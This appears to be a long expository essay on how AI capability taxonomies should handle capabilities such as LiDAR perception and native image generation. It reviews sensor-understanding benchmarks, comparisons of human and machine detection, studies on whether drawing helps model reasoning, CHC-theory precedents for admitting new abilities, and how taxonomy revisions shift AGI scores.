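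### Do multimodal models understand the sensor?

The networks in self-driving cars specialise in laser data. Multimodal language models, which accept images and other inputs alongside text, offer a different kind of evidence because testers can ask them what a measurement means. For example, thermal images use brightness or colour to represent temperature, but a model can often name the objects in them without interpreting those values as temperatures.

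In *Enhanced Vision-Language Models for Diverse Sensor Understanding*, Chung, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could recognise what is in thermal, depth and X-ray images and whether they understood how the sensor made them. In a depth image, each pixel's brightness represents distance. GPT-4o correctly answered 84.9 percent of questions about whether an object was present in a depth image, but only 33.6 percent of those about the sensor, such as what a change from dark to light means physically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was worse at finding objects (63.3 percent) but better at the sensor questions (44.5 percent). The two abilities therefore seem partly separate, and understanding the sensor might belong under world knowledge and reasoning more than perception.

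Results on thermal images are more mixed. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models and found that some of the weaker ones relied on superficial colours. On one dataset, LLaVA-1.5 could tell thermal images from ordinary photographs 68 percent of the time, but changing the colour scheme reduced this to 44 percent, which is below chance. Two other models sometimes gave a person's temperature as 37°C, apparently relying on normal body temperature rather than the image.

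Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model overall, was off by an average of 1.9°C when estimating the temperature at a marked point, compared with 2.7°C for humans. But it was worse than humans at deciding which of two people had, for example, the warmer forehead (74 percent correct, compared with 84). The images came with a colour bar showing the temperature scale, so a model could do well at the first task by matching the point's colour to the bar, which is a useful skill but doesn't require knowing that the camera detects emitted heat.

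After training on thermal data, a small version of the Qwen model reduced its error at marked points from 2.9 to 1.6°C, and its accuracy at comparing two people rose from 44 to 58 percent. Some of the earlier failures were therefore due to unfamiliarity with thermal data. *RGB-Th-Bench* (2025) reports that models' ability with ordinary images ultimately limited their performance on pairs of ordinary and thermal images, as one would expect if interpreting thermal images relies on existing visual abilities.

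Radar gives less evidence that models understand the data. *Can Language Models Understand mmWave Data?* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and a Gemini 2.5 model could tell from radar points if a person was moving. GPT-4o was right in 92 percent of the moving cases and 4 percent of the static ones, and Gemini in 87.2 and 3.2 percent, because both mostly answered "move". On an equal mix of cases, they would have scored 48 and 45 percent, slightly below chance. A test that used only moving people would have wrongly suggested that both models were good at detecting movement.

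For driving, *ObsDriveBench* (2026) gave three models LiDAR and radar data as views from above, along with camera images. Adding this data raised their average scores on spatial questions by 4.5, 1.8 and 0.7 points, but the gains don't show whether the models understood the LiDAR and radar data as distance measurements or as maps.

*Beyond Omni* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces UniSense, a model trained on eight kinds of sensor data, including point clouds, radar, touch and smell. The researchers kept the underlying language model fixed and added components that translate each kind of data into a form it can use. UniSense outperformed both general and specialised models on most of 12 benchmarks. This partly fits the view that many modalities can share one set of reasoning abilities, but the researchers also added small networks inside the language model for each kind of sensor.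 Depth, thermal and touch data entered through the same route as image patches, while point clouds and radar needed their own routes.

Most of the general-purpose models in these tests are well behind the current frontier, so the results are better evidence about how to test understanding of sensor data than about how well today's best models understand it.

### Comparing LiDAR systems with people

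Researchers usually score LiDAR detection by average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms, with 100 as a perfect score. On the Waymo Open Dataset, a box around a vehicle counts as correct if the volume it shares with the true box is at least 70 percent of the volume the two cover together. For a car 4.5 metres long, a box of the right size could be about 80 centimetres too far forward and still pass.

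*STELLAR* (2026) reports a score of 75.7 for a model first trained on a large collection of other driving data, compared with 66.8 for the same model without that training. The scores also depend on whether the model got each object's heading right, and they include objects with as few as one laser point. According to *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* (2026), researchers commonly limit the test to 75 metres, so it reveals little about more distant hazards.

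Qi and colleagues measured how well people do by asking three experienced labellers to draw boxes around the vehicles in five recordings. *DetZero* (2023) later tested a newer system on the same recordings.

| Standard for a correct box | People | Waymo's system (2021) | DetZero (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent overlap | 86.5 | 85.4 | 90.2 |
| 80 percent overlap | 60.5 | 56.9 | 67.6 |
| 80 percent overlap, ignoring height | 86.3 | 87.6 | 90.0 |

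This comes closest to a human baseline for LiDAR perception, and DetZero beat the average labeller on all three measures. But three professionals are not a representative sample of adults, and five recordings are very few. The answer key also came from human labellers, so a system that placed a box more accurately than they did would lose points. Average precision requires a confidence rating for each box. The professionals gave none, so Qi and colleagues used the number of laser points in the box, which may have affected the human scores.

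The human labellers and the automatic systems may not have had the same information either. *DetZero* describes the human labels as based on single scans, while its own system used whole recordings. Both automatic systems could use data from after the moment they were labelling, which a moving car doesn't have. On a larger set of recordings, Waymo's full system scored 84.5 for vehicles, but its detector scored 74.6 from a single scan. The comparison therefore measures how well a machine can label recordings, and probably overstates how well a car perceives the road as it drives.

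Crash rates measure performance on real roads. Waymo reports that its cars drove 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026. They had 0.71 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the estimated 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 94 percent less common. Waymo adjusted the human figures for where its cars drive. It also adjusted the human figure for injury crashes to include those that people don't report to the police. It could not adjust for the time of day, which also affects risk.

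The company has an interest in these numbers, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, reached a broadly similar conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles and counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers overall, and 81 percent lower for crashes with injuries. The results varied by city: 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to discard or reclassify many reports before making the comparison, and they consider the federal data system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

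These results are good evidence that the cars are safer than the average driver where they operate, but much weaker evidence about perception. Human drivers crash not only because they fail to see something but also because they are drunk, tired or distracted, and Waymo's cars also have cameras, radar and cautious driving software. Perception also can't prevent every crash. In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 percent, but front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48 percent, perhaps because a car can do little when another runs into it from behind. To isolate what LiDAR perception contributes, testers would have to run the same driving software with and without the laser data, preferably in simulation.

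## Where native image generation fits

LiDAR perception is an input that people lack. Native image generation is an output, and it is harder to classify because people make pictures too. A person imagines a scene and draws it by hand, while a model with this ability outputs the picture directly, much as it outputs text.

### How a model makes a picture

*UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies systems that both interpret and make images by how closely the two abilities are joined. In an end-to-end system, developers train a single network to do both. In a decoupled system, developers connect separately trained modules. In an agentic system, a language model sends a written request to a different model, which makes the image. Image generation is clearly native in an end-to-end system and clearly not in an agentic one.

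Decoupled systems are a borderline case. Wen and colleagues count them as native but are inconsistent about which systems are decoupled. In their text, they describe the model OneCAT as a typical decoupled system and UniPic2 as an end-to-end one, but in their table of models they reverse the two labels. A taxonomy probably shouldn't depend on a distinction that the researchers who proposed it apply inconsistently.

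BAGEL, a widely used model from 2025, is a useful example because its design is public. *Visual-OPSD* (2026) lists its main parts. They include a language model, an encoder that lets the language model take in images, and a component from the image generator FLUX that converts pictures to and from a compressed form called a latent. BAGEL makes a picture in roughly these steps:

1. It takes in the request, including any images, as a sequence of numbers.
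2. It writes text one piece at a time, which may include a plan for the picture.
3. It produces a marker that opens an image, which switches it from writing to drawing.
4. It fills a latent with random noise and adjusts the numbers repeatedly until they represent a picture that fits the conversation so far.
5. The FLUX component converts the latent into pixels.
6. A second marker closes the image. The picture is now part of the conversation, so the model can examine it and then write more or draw again.

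The fourth step uses a technique called flow matching. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, give the formula they used to train BAGEL. They mix each number *o* from a real picture's latent with a random number *ε* to get *t* × *o* + (1 − *t*) × *ε*, where *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished picture). The network receives the mixture and learns to predict *ε* − *o*, the difference between the noise and the picture.

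Suppose *o* is 0.8, *ε* is −0.4 and *t* is 0.25. The mixture is −0.1, and the correct prediction is −1.2. Three quarters of the way to the real picture remains, so subtracting three quarters of the prediction gives −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, which is *o*. When the model makes a new picture, its early predictions are rough, so it subtracts only a small part of each prediction before making the next.

Other native models, such as Janus-Pro, build a picture from image tokens, producing one after another as they do with text.

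### Where the taxonomies put it

Burnell and colleagues divide the generation faculty into text, audio, action and thought. They say that thoughts can take the form of images, "akin to human visual imagination", but they have no entry for image output. Which entry applies therefore depends on how a system makes the picture.

| How the picture comes about | Closest entry under generation |
|---|---|
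| A robot draws with a pencil | Motor control |
| A model moves the mouse in a drawing program | Computer control |
| A model writes code that draws the picture | Code generation |
| A model sends a request to a separate image generator | Tool use |
| A model forms an inner image and does not show it | Thought |
| A model outputs the picture itself | None |

The taxonomy has no entry for testing a model that makes a picture itself, even though a model that gets the same picture by calling another program can get credit for using a tool. The entry for thought is a poor substitute because Burnell and colleagues define thoughts as internal and say they may be impossible to evaluate, whereas anyone can look at a finished picture.

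Hendrycks and colleagues treat image generation as an ability that people have. They relate it to imagery, one of the narrow abilities in CHC theory, and give it 3 of the 10 points for visual processing, or 3 percent of the total score. A system earns one point each for making simple pictures (such as a golden retriever playing in a park), complicated pictures (such as a horse with eight legs), and short videos (such as a bear catching a fish). The tests have no pass mark, so assessors have to judge what counts as proficient.

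GPT-4 earned none of these points, and GPT-5 earned two, which made up half its score for visual processing. Some tests in other domains also involve making images. One test of visual working memory is to remove a dock and a particular bird from a photograph without changing anything else. A test of memory retrieval is to draw as many different designs as possible in 60 seconds.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that a model computes a picture directly, while a person often needs tools to express a complicated mental image. They use the picture as a measurable proxy for imagination. They disable tools for some tests, such as arithmetic, but state no such rule for visual generation, so a model that used a separate image generator could presumably earn the same points as one that generates images itself.

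The two groups are partly describing different things. Burnell and colleagues are right that no person can output a picture without moving, but people can imagine a dog in a park and show someone what they imagined, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out. In the terms used earlier, native image generation is a new output that serves a familiar function.

### Imagery plus execution

One way to reconcile the two taxonomies is to treat image generation as a combination of imagery (forming a picture in the mind) and execution (making it visible). In people, the two can occur separately. Someone with an injured hand can still imagine a horse, and someone tracing a photograph needs little imagination. The division also fits the DeepMind taxonomy, which puts inner images under thought and defines generation as the ability to produce an output, as distinct from deciding what the output should be.

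The division between inner image and hand is less clear inside a model. BAGEL settles both what a picture contains and exactly how it looks while it adjusts the latent, and its decoder then only converts those numbers into pixels. The decoder therefore has little of the skill that distinguishes a good draughtsman from a poor one. The latent also differs from a person's inner image, because someone who imagines a street doesn't usually decide the position of every brick before drawing it.

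The decomposition also leaves out knowledge and correction. Drawing a diagram of photosynthesis requires knowing how photosynthesis works, which the DeepMind taxonomy covers under memory. People also look at what they have drawn and fix it, and some native models can do something similar. *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* (2026) describes a loop in which a model plans a drawing, makes it, examines the result and plans the next one. Scoring only the first picture would miss this ability.

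The most important question is whether a model can use the images it generates as people use mental imagery. GPT-5's scores give a reason to doubt this, because it earned two of three points for generating images but neither of the two points for visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating and folding shapes. This is weak evidence, since a system earns the visual reasoning points only if it is proficient at every task in that category. Several groups have since tested the question directly.

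### Drawing as a way of thinking

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested Veo 3, a video model made by their employer, Google DeepMind. They gave it a starting image and an instruction, such as to slide a red circle through a maze to a green one. They call this "chain-of-frames" reasoning because a video can show a solution frame by frame, as a language model can write one out step by step. Veo 3 managed a wide range of tasks it had no special training for, including finding the edges of objects and completing symmetrical patterns.

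Veo 3 solved 78 percent of 5-by-5 mazes at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14 percent for its predecessor, Veo 2. Ten attempts make a model look much more reliable than one. If the mazes were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model with only a 14 percent chance of success on each attempt would score 78 percent over ten.

Veo 3 also scored below chance on visual analogies that involved reflecting or rotating an object. Google's service uses a language model to rewrite requests before the video model receives them, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the sudokus. They found, however, that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes from the image. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3 separately in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* and concluded that video models were "not yet reliable" as reasoners on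 their own, particularly over long sequences of events and under strict geometric rules.

Solving a maze in a video shows that a model can act out a solution. To find out whether pictures improve its thinking, researchers have to compare the same model with and without drawing. *MentisOculi* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) used five kinds of puzzle that people tend to solve by picturing each move, such as folding paper or getting a car out of a crowded car park. Versions of Gemini that drew intermediate pictures did no better overall than versions that reasoned only in text, and often did worse.

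Zeller and colleagues then replaced the models' drawings with correct ones. This helped a great deal on the task of choosing pieces to fill an outline, but on the two folding tasks it only brought the models back to about the level of their text-only counterparts. Bad drawings were therefore part of the problem, but the models also failed to use correct ones well.

*Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (Yu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which models described a picture that would help with a question, obtained that picture, and then answered. In 13 pairings of a vision-language model with an image generator, the extra picture lowered accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points. Two native models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro-7B, each did worse on eight of ten tasks.

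*See2Think* (Yan, Yan et al., 2026) tested models on 1,200 visual problems that they could not easily solve from a written description. The models specified operations such as highlighting an object or adding a line to a diagram, and a separate program carried them out. This setup tests whether pictures help a model reason, but not whether the model can make them.

| Model and task | What makes the picture | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
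|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL: would an object fit in a given place? | BAGEL | 46.7% | 72.4% |
| Janus-Pro-7B: the same task | Janus-Pro-7B | 34.3% | 24.8% |
| BAGEL: finding small details in large images | BAGEL | 67.0% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash: the same task | Nano Banana, Google's image model | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5: the 1,200 visual problems | A separate drawing program | 50.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash: the same problems | A separate drawing program | 57.0% | 56.2% |

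The large losses on small details occur because a generator redraws the scene and may change the detail being tested. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a small blue stool became a large white one. On 43 questions where the model requested a close-up, cropping the original image gave 72 percent accuracy, compared with 51 percent for a generated close-up. In a sample of failures, though, the researchers traced 66 percent to a bad description of the picture and 28 percent to bad drawing.

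Yu and colleagues found a consistent gain only on the question of whether an object would fit somewhere, with accuracy rising in 12 of the 13 pairings. But when they kept one model's description the same and changed only the picture of the object in place, the picture added just 1.9 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. The models may have benefited mainly from describing the arrangement.

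Yan and colleagues also gave models plausible but wrong pictures. On the problems about three-dimensional scenes, the four models averaged 63 percent with text alone, 64 percent with the pictures they had requested and 50 percent with wrong ones. The wrong pictures clearly misled the models. The requested pictures may have helped so little partly because the drawing program did not always carry out requests faithfully, a problem Yan and colleagues call the clearest bottleneck.

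The best evidence for thinking with pictures comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained BAGEL on worked solutions to particular kinds of problem, using either text alone or text alternating with pictures. Training with pictures clearly improved results on several tasks, including unfolding punched paper, following a bouncing ball and inferring an unseen side of a stack of cubes. On the paper task, the version that drew needed less than a quarter as many training examples to match the version that described each stage in words.

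Drawing did not help with mazes or with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Wu and colleagues argue that a model needs to track only one or two positions in these tasks, which it can easily do without a picture. They tested this by training a small program to predict BAGEL's position in a maze from its internal activity, while BAGEL solved the maze without stating that position. After BAGEL had trained on mazes, the program's predictions were almost perfect.

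These results are compatible with the failures in the other studies, which mostly tested models without such training. Wen and colleagues, for example, chose 3,000 questions where drawing seemed likely to help, but found that it usually lowered accuracy, with exceptions in some spatial tasks, visual illusions and puzzles with several rounds. Models can apparently learn to think with pictures when the situation is hard to put into words, but learning to make pictures does not automatically teach them to do this. All the models in these studies are older than GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4, so current models may do better.

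A taxonomy should list image output under generation, beside text and audio, and visual imagination under thought. Testers can measure image output from the pictures. They can test imagination by comparing a model's answers when it draws and when it doesn't, which partly overcomes the problem that its thoughts are hidden.

### Grading a picture

The simplest image tests measure fidelity, or whether a picture shows what the request specified. Hendrycks and colleagues include a request for Abraham Lincoln touching his toes, barefoot, while George Washington does chin-ups in boots. A picture with the boots on Lincoln would contain all the right things, but one would be on the wrong man. For edits, a tester also has to check that nothing else changed. Wiedemer and colleagues had three people judge separately whether Veo had made the requested edit and whether it had made only that edit.

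Other requests depend on knowledge or reasoning that the wording doesn't supply. A model needs to know an elephant's anatomy to draw a labelled diagram of one, and it has to work out where each coloured square goes to complete a symmetrical pattern. *UReason* (2026) reports that image benchmarks have moved from explicit instructions toward this kind of implicit reasoning, and it measures how a model's written reasoning affects the picture it then makes. Failures on these tests are harder to interpret because the model may have reasoned badly or drawn a correct idea badly.

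The method of grading matters as much as the request. A program can check every square of a symmetrical pattern or detect a path that crosses a maze wall, but most pictures have no single right answer. Wen and colleagues describe two benchmarks that handle this differently. MME-Unify measures how similar a generated image is to a set of candidate images, while UEval uses a separate checklist for each request. Their own evaluation used GPT-4o to rate intermediate pictures from 1 to 5. AI graders are cheap, but they may miss the same small errors that the image model makes. Similarity scores can also be misleading, since a horse with seven legs looks much like one with eight.

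### Comparing a model with people

The DeepMind protocol would have a representative sample of adults draw pictures from the same prompts as the model. Most adults draw poorly, so a model could reach a very high percentile through polish alone. Testers could reduce this bias by scoring content separately from polish. If the prompt asked for a horse with eight legs, a shaky pencil sketch with eight legs would then score higher on content than a beautiful painting with seven.

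Professional artists are a better comparison for polish, but a percentile among them wouldn't show how a model compares with people in general. The time limit could also decide the result. With one minute per picture, an artist can produce only a sketch, while a model may have time for a detailed painting. With a week, the artist can research the subject, make drafts and correct mistakes. Materials matter too, since an artist can produce a realistic street much faster with photo-editing software than with oil paint.

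Testers could report results for several time limits. Zeller and colleagues did this for the car-park puzzle with five doctoral students, two of whom co-wrote the study. They recorded how long each answer took, then calculated what the students would have scored if only answers within 5, 10 or 30 seconds had counted. Gemini 3's score fell between the students' scores at 5 and 10 seconds. For drawings, testers could save each artist's work after one minute, ten minutes and an hour. Separate sessions would be fairer, though, because an artist who expects to have an hour will start differently from one who has a minute.

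In a blind preference vote, people see two pictures made for the same request, without knowing who or what made them, and choose the better one. This prevents voters from favouring human work just because it is human, although they may recognise a model's usual style. It also captures qualities that are hard to put on a checklist. But voters may reward attractive colours and overlook a missing leg, especially if they don't reread the request. A vote shows only which picture people prefer, even if both are wrong. The comparison is unfair if a developer picks the best of ten generated pictures and the artist submits one.

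Testers can measure what a picture achieves, but only if it has a practical purpose. They could give one group of students a model's diagram of photosynthesis and another group an illustrator's, then compare how well the students understand the process. This takes longer than a vote, but a steady hand or an attractive style would count for little unless it helped the students learn.

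## Revising the taxonomy

LiDAR perception and native image generation both seem to fit the DeepMind taxonomy without a new faculty. Other capabilities may not fit so easily, and even a small addition to the taxonomy can change a system's score. A group can accommodate a new capability by widening an existing ability, adding a faculty, keeping a separate list of capabilities that people lack, or replacing the human categories with ones built from data on AI systems.

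### Four ways to make room

Widening the definition of an existing ability changes the taxonomy the least. For example, visual perception could be redefined to cover any signal that reveals where objects are, so laser scans wouldn't need a separate category. But a system that interpreted laser scans very well and photographs badly would then get one middling score for vision, and a reader of its profile couldn't tell which kind of input it handled badly. And if researchers widen definitions to cover every unexpected capability, no observation could show that the taxonomy is incomplete.

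A new faculty is much harder to overlook, since testers have to measure it to complete the profile. But plausible faculties are easy to think of. Schneider, Mayer and Newman (2016), in *Integrating Hot and Cool Intelligences*, repeat the psychologist Quinn McNemar's warning that a taxonomy can degenerate "into more and more factors of less and less importance". At some point, a taxonomy that keeps growing becomes too complicated to use and impossible to check.

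A separate list for capabilities that humans lack, such as LiDAR perception, keeps the comparison with people intact and old scores valid. This is probably the best default, but such a list is easy to neglect, because a developer has little reason to pay for a test if the system gains nothing by passing it and loses nothing by failing it. The separation is also already incomplete, since DeepMind's main taxonomy includes text perception, which people lack.

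Rebuilding the taxonomy from data is the most ambitious option. In principle, its categories would describe the systems being tested. But factor analyses of AI models have mostly produced either one dominant factor or clusters that look little like faculties, and the results depend on which models are included. A taxonomy built this way might need replacing with each generation of models. It could also miss a capability that only one system has, which is the kind a revision is meant to include.

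### How psychologists admit an ability

CHC theory is a useful precedent because its developers expected to revise it. Schneider, Mayer and Newman write that researchers have a standing invitation to extend the theory if their evidence is good enough. John Carroll's survey had identified about 10 broad abilities, and by 2016 the theory had 16. The additions included touch and smell, which are closer to reasonable guesses than to established findings. Psychologists hypothesised them partly because each sense has its own regions of the cortex, but the evidence for distinct abilities is much better for sight and hearing.

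Social intelligence was harder to establish as a distinct ability. Edward Thorndike argued for its importance in 1920, and psychologists soon had a test for it, but the scores were hard to distinguish from verbal test scores and predicted little that ordinary tests didn't. Attempts to measure it kept failing for decades. Then J. P. Guilford developed tests that did measure something distinct from verbal ability. At least part of the problem had been the tests, so a rejected capability should remain open to reconsideration.

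Schneider, Mayer and Newman propose six conditions for accepting a new broad ability, drawing partly on Gardner's criteria:

- Researchers can describe what it covers clearly enough for another team to write new tests.
- Test-takers can demonstrate it by doing something, not just by describing themselves.
- It behaves like established abilities, which develop with age and correlate positively with one another.
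- Different kinds of test for it correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of other abilities.
- It predicts something important that established abilities do not.
- It has links to specific neural modules that evolved to help people survive and reproduce.

The evolutionary condition would exclude every capability that only AI systems have. Schneider and colleagues use it to reject a "digital intelligence" for computer skills, since natural selection has had no time to produce one. Applied strictly, it might also exclude reading and writing, which are very recent in evolutionary terms but make up one of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues adapted from CHC theory. The condition is sensible for humans, because without some such limit almost any useful skill could count as an intelligence, but machines need a different limit. Development with age also has no obvious equivalent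 in a finished model.

The best substitute is to require that a proposed ability predict something important. Raymond Cattell used the term "bloated specifics" for false abilities that researchers create by putting several near-identical tests into one study. The tests correlate, so a factor appears, but it predicts nothing outside the study. A company could do the same by publishing twenty benchmarks made from one collection of laser scans. Requiring the scores to predict, say, how often a robot bumps into things would reveal that the ability is false.

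This requirement is not very strict, even for people. After psychologists account for general intelligence, many broad abilities explain only a further 2 to 6 percent of the variation in an outcome. Schneider and colleagues say they know of no theory, including Cattell's, in which every part has fully met the requirement.

### Emotional intelligence as a test case

Emotional intelligence, the ability to perceive, understand and manage emotions, is the most instructive recent candidate for addition to the taxonomy. *Emotional Intelligence Is a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (MacCann, Joseph and colleagues, 2014) tested whether it belongs beside abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing. The study analysed data from 688 college and community college students on 15 measures of five established abilities and six measures of emotional ability.

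Two statistical models fitted the data adequately. One had eight correlated factors, three of them emotional (perception, understanding and management). The other had a general factor at the top and emotional intelligence as a single broad ability below it, with a loading of 0.80 on the general factor. The two therefore share 64 percent of their variation, and the remaining 36 percent of the variation in emotional intelligence is distinct from the general factor. MacCann and colleagues took the result as support for adding emotional intelligence to CHC theory. But because both models fitted, the data are consistent with either one emotional heading or three.

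Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019), in *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, repeated the analysis with different tests and 830 people, and again found support for a hierarchical structure. *How multidimensional is emotional intelligence* (2021) used another test and found that only emotion regulation had enough reliable variation beyond a general ability factor to justify its own score. These results support a broad heading fairly well, but they give weaker support for reporting each of its parts separately. When Joel Schneider and Kevin McGrew revised CHC theory in 2018, they gave emotional intelligence a tentative place, which seems about right for the evidence they had.

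The people who judged emotional intelligence as a candidate had a stake in it. John Mayer, who co-wrote the six conditions, helped create the best-known test of emotional intelligence, and Daniel Newman co-wrote the 2014 study. Their paper finds that emotional intelligence satisfies the evolutionary condition "easily", but they also say there is no rush to reach a firm conclusion. Independent researchers could try the analysis with other tests, as Evans and colleagues did.

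### Should evidence about mechanisms change the list?

Neuroscientists have similarly argued about whether brain data should change the list of mental functions. In 2005, Cathy Price and Karl Friston pointed out that a single brain region often responds during many tasks. A region that researchers had associated with recognising written words also responded when people named pictures or read braille. Price and Friston argued that neuroscientists should describe a region's function in terms that explain all the tasks that engage it, even if this means giving up familiar psychological labels.

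The philosopher Colin Klein replied in 2012 that a label broad enough to cover everything a brain region does is unlikely to be informative about the mind. "Sensorimotor integration", for example, could describe many activities. Klein suggested that a region's function depends on context, so neuroscientists should say what it does in a given situation instead of looking for one abstract job. Anyone who renamed faculties after components inside an AI model would face the same problem. If one component contributed to arithmetic, translation and chess, a user would probably learn nothing about what the model can do from a name that covered all three.

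Russell Poldrack and colleagues took a more practical approach with the Cognitive Atlas, an online database of mental functions and the tasks researchers use to study them. It lists functions and tasks separately and records which tasks are supposed to measure which functions. This separation is worth copying because, if someone later shows that a supposed attention test mostly measures eyesight, testers can change the link without discarding the test results or removing attention from the taxonomy.

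### Rules for admission, merger and removal

The precedents suggest a few working rules for an AI taxonomy:

1. Admit a capability provisionally once separate teams can test it by different methods and agree on what counts as failure.
2. Make the entry permanent only if its scores predict results on new tasks better than the existing entries do.
3. Put it at the lowest level that fits, and promote it later if the evidence improves.
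4. Merge two entries if no system does much better on one than on the other and neither adds anything to predictions.
5. Remove an entry if repeated attempts to measure it fail, or if it predicts nothing, but not because every system passes.
6. Keep the separate results after a merger or removal, so that someone can reverse it.

LiDAR perception would easily qualify for a provisional entry because several public datasets test it. The second rule is harder to meet, because researchers would need to show, across a fair number of systems, that LiDAR scores predict something like safe navigation in the dark better than ordinary vision scores do.

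Low correlations between tests are a poor reason on their own to remove a category. Schneider and colleagues say that if memory tests turned out not to correlate, they would keep the concept of memory because it is too useful to give up, but they would doubt that averaging the tests measures any single ability. The same reasoning suggests keeping memory as a category for AI systems but reporting its tests separately, since these systems' memory scores have so far shown little sign of belonging together.

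The rules also apply to human entries. Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition will probably turn out to be irrelevant to artificial systems, so an entry could be well established in people but useless for predicting what a machine will do. Deleting it would make the taxonomy more useful for predicting machine behavior, but the taxonomy would then be a worse description of the human range that AGI is supposed to match.

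### What a revision does to a score

Adding a domain to the taxonomy can change a system's score even if the system stays the same. GPT-5 has 57 of 100 points across the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use, each worth 10 points. If they added an eleventh domain of equal weight, GPT-5's score would rise to 60.9 percent (67 of 110) with full marks in the new domain, or fall to 51.8 percent (57 of 110) with none.

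If a system averages *S* percent over *n* equally weighted domains, adding another on which it scores *x* percent changes its average by (*x* − *S*)/(*n* + 1) points. A new domain would raise GPT-5's average if the model scored above 57 percent on it and lower the average if the model scored below that.

Other revisions also change the total:

| Revision | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.0% |
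| Add an eleventh domain, with full marks | 60.9% |
| Add an eleventh domain, with no marks | 51.8% |
| Give a new ability a fifth of visual processing, with full marks | 58.2% |
| Give a new ability a fifth of visual processing, with no marks | 56.2% |
| Merge the two long-term memory domains and average their scores | 61.1% |
| Remove long-term memory storage | 63.3% |
| Remove mathematics | 52.2% |

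Placing a capability inside an existing domain changes the score much less than giving it a domain of its own, which is another reason to start low in the hierarchy. It is more troubling that treating long-term memory as one ability, as earlier versions of CHC theory did, would raise GPT-5's score by slightly more than passing a whole new domain would. Removing mathematics because GPT-5 has mastered it would lower the score by almost 5 points, and a later system could then become worse at mathematics without anyone noticing.

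A score therefore needs a version number, and two scores are comparable only if they come from the same version. Testers who want to follow progress across a revision must rescore at least one older system. On the original ten domains, GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, a gain of 30 points. Suppose that GPT-5 passes the eleventh domain and GPT-4 fails it. GPT-5's score would rise to 61 percent, and comparing that with GPT-4's old score would suggest a gain of 34 points. Rescored on eleven domains, GPT-4 would have 24.5 percent, so the gain on the new list would be 36 points.

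Testers can rescore an old system only if they can still run it or have kept detailed results. Companies withdraw models, so testers should save the answers as well as the total scores. A new capability may also need tests that nobody gave the old system. In that case, the system's score on the new version of the taxonomy is unknown, and testers can't use that system to link the two versions.

DeepMind's framework avoids some of this because it doesn't combine its scores into a total. Adding a human faculty would leave the other ten percentiles unchanged, but being above the human median on every faculty would then mean exceeding eleven medians instead of ten. This test can't be applied to a faculty that people lack, because there is no human median for it.

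The comparison with people also fails in the single-score scheme. If LiDAR perception were added as an eleventh domain, an adult with full marks in the other ten would score 100 of 110, or 91 percent, so the well-educated adult who sets the standard would no longer meet it.

To prevent this, a taxonomy needs a human core that lists only things people can do, and any total meant to measure AGI should leave out capabilities that people lack. The core should be "fixed" in the sense that only evidence about people can change it. Psychologists may still discover or reclassify human abilities, as the history of emotional intelligence shows, so the core may need editing. A surprising result from an AI system could prompt psychologists to look for an ability they had overlooked, or lead to new tests, but it would not be enough to add or delete an entry.

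### Should non-human capabilities count toward AGI?

Keeping capabilities that humans lack out of the total assumes that AGI concerns only the human range. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines it that way. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that he means a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can—and I mean all", up to the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. That standard is far higher than a well-educated adult, but it is still limited to human capabilities. A milestone needs some limit, because otherwise every new sensor would add to the requirements and move it further away.

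Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former Meta researcher, thinks the idea is confused. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he wrote with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, argues that people are specialised animals who feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Evolution made us good at what survival required. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, but only compared with other people, since it isn't difficult to write a program that plays much better. Many animals can also do things people do badly, such as echolocate.

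Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with it could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would rather measure how quickly a system learns than test it against a list of abilities, human or not, because the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited. They also expect specialists to outperform generalists when resources are limited, and say that different AIs should handle protein folding and laundry.

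Hassabis had already answered an earlier version of this argument, which LeCun made on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he considers the brain general because an architecture like it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Although people may be poor at chess, they invented it, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

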